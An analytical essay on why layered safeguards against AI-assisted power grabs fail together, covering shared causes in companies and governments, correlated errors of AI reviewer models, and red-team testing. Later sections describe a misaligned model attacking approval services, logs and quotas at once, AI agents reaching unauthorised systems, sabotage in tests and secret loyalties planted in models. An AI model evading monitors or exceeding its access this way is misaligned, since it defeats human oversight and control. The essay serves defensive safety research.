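Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use an example of ten safety techniques to show how much the benefit of layering depends on the techniques failing independently. If each technique had a 10% chance of failing and they always failed together, the chance that all ten failed would still be 10%, and nine of them would add nothing.

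Extra checks soon add little protection, because the shared cause disables them too. If a company has two checks and a fifth of each check's failures come from a shared cause, adding a third check cuts the chance that all of them fail from 2.6% to 2.1%. Keeping two checks and halving the shared fraction would cut it further, to 1.8%.

All these inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for safeguards against AI-assisted power grabs. Nuclear engineers have better data. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* draws on 15 years of reported equipment failures.

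When data are scarce, experts can estimate β by scoring a system's defences. Shorthill and colleagues adapt a method of grading eight features, including how different the components are, how far apart they are and how well staff test them. For hardware, the worst grades give a β of 0.3 and the best give 0.001. For software, they raise the upper limit to 0.999, because backup components running identical software have identical defects. An AI company could grade its own safeguards this way, though the result would be an opinion rather than a measurement.

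The real chance that the safeguards fail together is also higher than the formula gives, because a plotter will look for a weakness they share, whereas an accident would strike at random.

### Shared causes inside a company

A chief executive may employ the approvers, pay the auditor and manage the team that runs the log, and can then weaken all three safeguards by replacing a few people. An administrator can have similar control without being chief executive. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) cites Terry Childs, an engineer who ran San Francisco's city network and denied others control of parts of it. In 2008 the city waited 12 days for him to give up the passwords.

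The safeguards are less likely to fail together if the people who run them answer to different bosses. The head of security could run approvals, an outside auditor could keep cryptographic hashes of the log, and independent directors could hire the evaluators. The chief executive would be unable to dismiss any of them. With this arrangement, more people would learn the company's secrets, decisions would take longer, and the three groups would argue about who is responsible when something goes wrong.

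Several checks may also run on one computer system. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, which required several people to sign large transfers. The hackers had altered the web page on which the signers viewed the transfer, so everyone saw a routine payment and signed a different one. Adding more signers who used the same page would probably not have helped.

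An AI company's approvals, logs and computing quotas might similarly all depend on one login system. Whoever controlled it could forge approvals, act under a colleague's name and raise their own quota. The company could run the log on separate software, in a separate cloud account, under different administrators. It would then maintain two systems, and a fault in either could stop work. Staffing the second system day and night would take at least five more full-time employees, since a week has 168 hours.

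A company may also use one AI model to review its code, approval requests and logs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that when related models write, defend and test software, they may all miss the same flaws. Buying the reviewer from another developer only partly solves this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

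*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. These studies measured unintentional errors, so a rival's model might still detect a secret loyalty that an executive had planted in his own company's model.

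The most useful evidence comes from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which tested filters that decide whether an AI agent's next action may go ahead. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions. Both missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. In the beta factor model, that means nearly half of their misses had a shared cause, though some of the actions may have been hard for any judge to recognise. When a list of fixed rules was paired with one AI judge, both missed only 1.3% of dangerous actions, almost exactly what independence would predict.

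Simple rules may therefore complement an AI reviewer better than a second AI would. They take little computing power to run, but someone has to keep them up to date, and Yang's rules missed more than half of the dangerous actions in a field they were not written for. Yang also did not test the rules against an attacker who knew them and worded his requests to avoid them.

### Shared causes in government

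When one party holds the presidency and both chambers of Congress, lawmakers may decline to issue subpoenas, tolerate the dismissal of inspectors, and confirm sympathetic judges. These checks are formally separate but depend on the same few hundred politicians. A country can make them more independent of each other by giving some powers to the opposition, appointing judges for long terms, and letting states enforce their own laws. For instance, California's attorney general can enforce the state's AI safety law without the president's permission.

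This costs companies money, because they have to follow several sets of rules, and it lets a stubborn minority delay things that voters want. A federal law that replaced the states' AI laws would spare companies that expense but make the remaining checks more dependent on whoever controls the federal government.

An emergency can suspend checks that have nothing else in common. Suppose an approval rule, a log and an inspector each fail 10% of the time. A fifth of the failures of the approval rule and the log happen when an administrator disables both, and a tenth of the failures of all three happen when an emergency suspends them together. The chance that all three fail together is about 1.2%. Dividing the administrator's powers so that those failures became independent would reduce the risk only to 1.1%, while making the emergency failures independent instead would reduce it to 0.3%. The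 emergency matters more because it disables all three checks at once, even though it causes fewer failures.

Emergency powers should therefore expire within days unless the legislature votes to continue them, and the law should list some checks that no emergency can suspend, such as the logging of military AI. In the United States, by contrast, a national emergency continues for as long as the president renews it each year, and he can veto a resolution to end it. Presidents have renewed one emergency concerning Iran every year since 1979.

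A short limit could interrupt the response to a real war if legislators could not meet. Remote voting would solve that problem and would have helped the members who had to get past soldiers in Seoul, but it would expose the vote to hackers.

### When the attacker is a misaligned model

A misaligned model that can reach the software the checks run on could bypass them without frightening an approver or winning an election. Pistillo and colleagues argue that governments should treat such a model as an insider, since it has authorised access to files, networks and staff. More than 1.3 million people had used the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, but officials designed their insider-threat programmes to deal with human insiders, and most of the rules refer to "a person" or to personnel. The researchers want agencies to test each model in the setting where it will work, monitor it continuously and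 revoke its access if it misbehaves.

They also caution that a model which sabotages its task in an artificial test may not do so in real use. But in 2026 AI agents did reach real systems that they were not authorised to use, as Leicht recounts in *Locked Down*.

Developers should assume that a capable model can attack any check on a network it can reach. It could attack the approval service, the log and the quotas within the same minute, before anyone had investigated the first fault. Putting these checks under separate administrators or political parties would do little to stop them from failing together, because they all run on software the model can attack. Some parts of the system should therefore stay offline or be handled by people.

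| Part of the system | Where to keep it | What that costs |
|---|---|---|
| Key shares for archived weights | Devices that never connect to a network, in different buildings | People have to travel to use them |
| Fingerprints of the log | A printed copy with the auditor | Entries since the last printout remain exposed |
| The list of approvers and the number required | A paper copy that the auditor compares with the live settings | Legitimate changes take longer |
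| Emergency shutdown | A manual power switch at the data centre | One careless or malicious person can stop the service |
| Restarting a suspect model, or releasing armed drones at home | People who meet in person | Hours of delay |

Most everyday checks have to stay in software, because a person with a paper list can't supervise thousands of agents. Offline checks should cover decisions that are rare and hard to reverse.

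People are also an imperfect defence, because a model could deceive them as the hackers deceived Bybit's signers. To reduce this risk, the signing device should have its own screen that shows the actual request in plain words, and the approver should phone the requester about anything unusual. A power switch won't stop a model that has already copied itself to machines elsewhere.

### Whether a determined leader would remove them

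Forethought accepts that anyone powerful enough to seize a country might abolish the safeguards first, but gives three reasons to build them anyway. Removing some safeguards would hurt other powerful people, who could resist. Many would-be usurpers may be opportunists who would take power if it were easy but would not spend years dismantling obstacles. And since nobody yet knows who will have the chance to seize power, even powerful leaders have reason to support safeguards now. That last reason will weaken once one leader can see that he is ahead.

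The historical evidence for the first reason is mixed. Viktor Orbán's party won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010. A rule required four-fifths of members to agree on how to draft a new constitution, but the party repealed it with its two-thirds majority. It then passed a new constitution with its own votes and lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62. In November 2012, the European Union's top court ruled against the early retirements, but many of the judges had already left. The party did all of this in public, and the opposition could not stop it.

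An AI company could easily repeat the mistake in Hungary's four-fifths rule. If copying the weights takes four signatures but changing that number takes two, then two signatures are effectively enough to copy the weights.

Resistance achieved more in Poland. In July 2017, after large protests, the president vetoed two of the governing party's three bills to take control of the courts, but he signed revised versions five months later. The party still had to face competitive elections, and it lost its majority in 2023. Visibility does little to protect checks on power if the public approves of removing them. In Peru, President Alberto Fujimori closed Congress in April 1992 with the army's support, and polls showed that most Peruvians approved.

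These cases suggest that visibility often delays the removal of a safeguard but may not prevent it. All three leaders also needed many people to cooperate, including legislators, officials and soldiers. But inside an AI company, one engineer might be able to remove a safeguard in an evening, and outsiders might never hear about it.

A notice period can make removing a safeguard slower and more visible. Any change that loosened a safeguard would take effect only after 30 days, and the system would notify the board and an outside auditor on the first day. Changes that tightened a safeguard could take effect at once. But a badly designed rule would block legitimate work for a month. Executives would want an exception for minor repairs, and someone independent would have to decide what counted as minor.

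Forethought's point about opportunists is harder to test, because a coup that nobody attempts leaves no record. Orbán and Fujimori are famous because they persisted, so well-known cases are a poor guide to how many leaders would have given up. If eight in ten would-be usurpers were opportunists, safeguards that stopped only them would still prevent 80% of attempts. Nobody knows the true share, but plausibly many people would misuse a power they already had and yet would never spend years planning to get it.

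Even a leader who isn't planning a power grab may cut several safeguards at once to save money. Dung and Mai list unwillingness to pay for safety among the failures that alignment techniques could share, and external checks have the same weakness. This is a good reason to fund some safeguards, such as the outside auditor, from a budget that the company can't cut.

### When better security leaves fewer people in control

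Some measures against thieves and misaligned models make a power grab easier. For example, a company can protect a model by moving it to an isolated building where only a few cleared employees may use it. Those employees then have exclusive access, and fewer colleagues can see what they do with it.

Suppose 1,000 people can copy a model's weights, and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking them in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If only ten people have access, it is about 1%. But suppose each person who can see how the model is used has a 1% chance of noticing and reporting a plot. Someone is almost certain to report it if there are 1,000 such people, but the chance is less than 10% if there are only ten.

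The people who can see how the model is used don't have to be the same people who can copy its weights. A company could let ten people handle the weights and let 300 others see who is using the model and why, which would give a 95% chance that somebody reported the plot. The usage records would be valuable to spies, so most of the 300 should see summaries with the technical details removed.

Governments face the same conflict on a larger scale. Leicht, a commentator, expects American security agencies to gain control of frontier AI gradually, because each new restriction will address a real danger. Once the important information is classified, outsiders can't audit the decisions, and the agencies can argue that only they have the expertise to make them. He doesn't think officials are plotting anything, but the process he describes would give a later president a great deal of control.

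Leicht wants civilian agencies to keep a role. He also wants an investigator of AI incidents that can demand evidence but cannot regulate, like the board that investigates American plane crashes. He favours outside evaluators too, partly because they would weaken the argument that only the intelligence agencies understand the technology. These measures would give more people access to secrets, and some of those people might leak them.

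The conflict is sharpest over proposals to merge frontier development into one national project. Forethought acknowledges that a single project could be more secure against foreign spies and reduce the pressure to race. But the army and the civil service would depend on one supplier, and a secret loyalty or a software flaw could affect every system they used. If a government goes ahead, Forethought proposes that several organisations sell access to the models, and that courts, legislators and ideally allied countries help oversee the project.

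### Testing the whole system

Forethought recommends a realistic test in which one team would try both to get access to guardrail-free models and to insert a secret loyalty. This would test the refusal training, the security and the audits at once.

A test for the causes described here would have to go further. One member of the team should have the chief executive's real powers, such as reassigning staff and declaring an emergency. Another should direct a capable hacking model with no refusal training, working on an isolated copy of the company's systems. The team could also try to plant a loyalty to an invented person in a model that nobody outside the test will use. The approvers, the log's readers and the auditors should not know when the test will happen. Observers would record who noticed the attack, how long it took them, and whether they had the power to stop it.

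Even a good test can't show that joint failures are rare. To be 95% confident that an attack succeeds less than 1% of the time, testers would need about 300 attempts without a success, and no company will stage 300 simulated power grabs. In an afternoon, a company can instead disable the shared parts one at a time and see which checks stop working. If switching off the login system also stops the log, the company has found a shared cause of failure.

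Nobody can run a live test on Congress or the courts, but officials could rehearse a scenario in a tabletop exercise, with former legislators, judges and officers playing their old roles. That would reveal confusion about who may do what. It would not show whether people would defy the president in a real crisis, because they risk nothing by doing so in a rehearsal.

It is unclear whether any developer has run the full exercise. The better-documented tests, such as Yang's study of filters, AuditBench and OpenAI's trials of its automated approval check, each covered one part of the system. None included an executive who controlled several checks at once.

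Publishing a test in full would help other companies, but it would also give attackers a list of weaknesses. A developer could instead repair the faults first, then publish only the method and the overall result. A real plotter could also tell suspicious staff that they were watching a test. An outsider should therefore hold a sealed description of each test, and every employee should have that person's telephone number to check.
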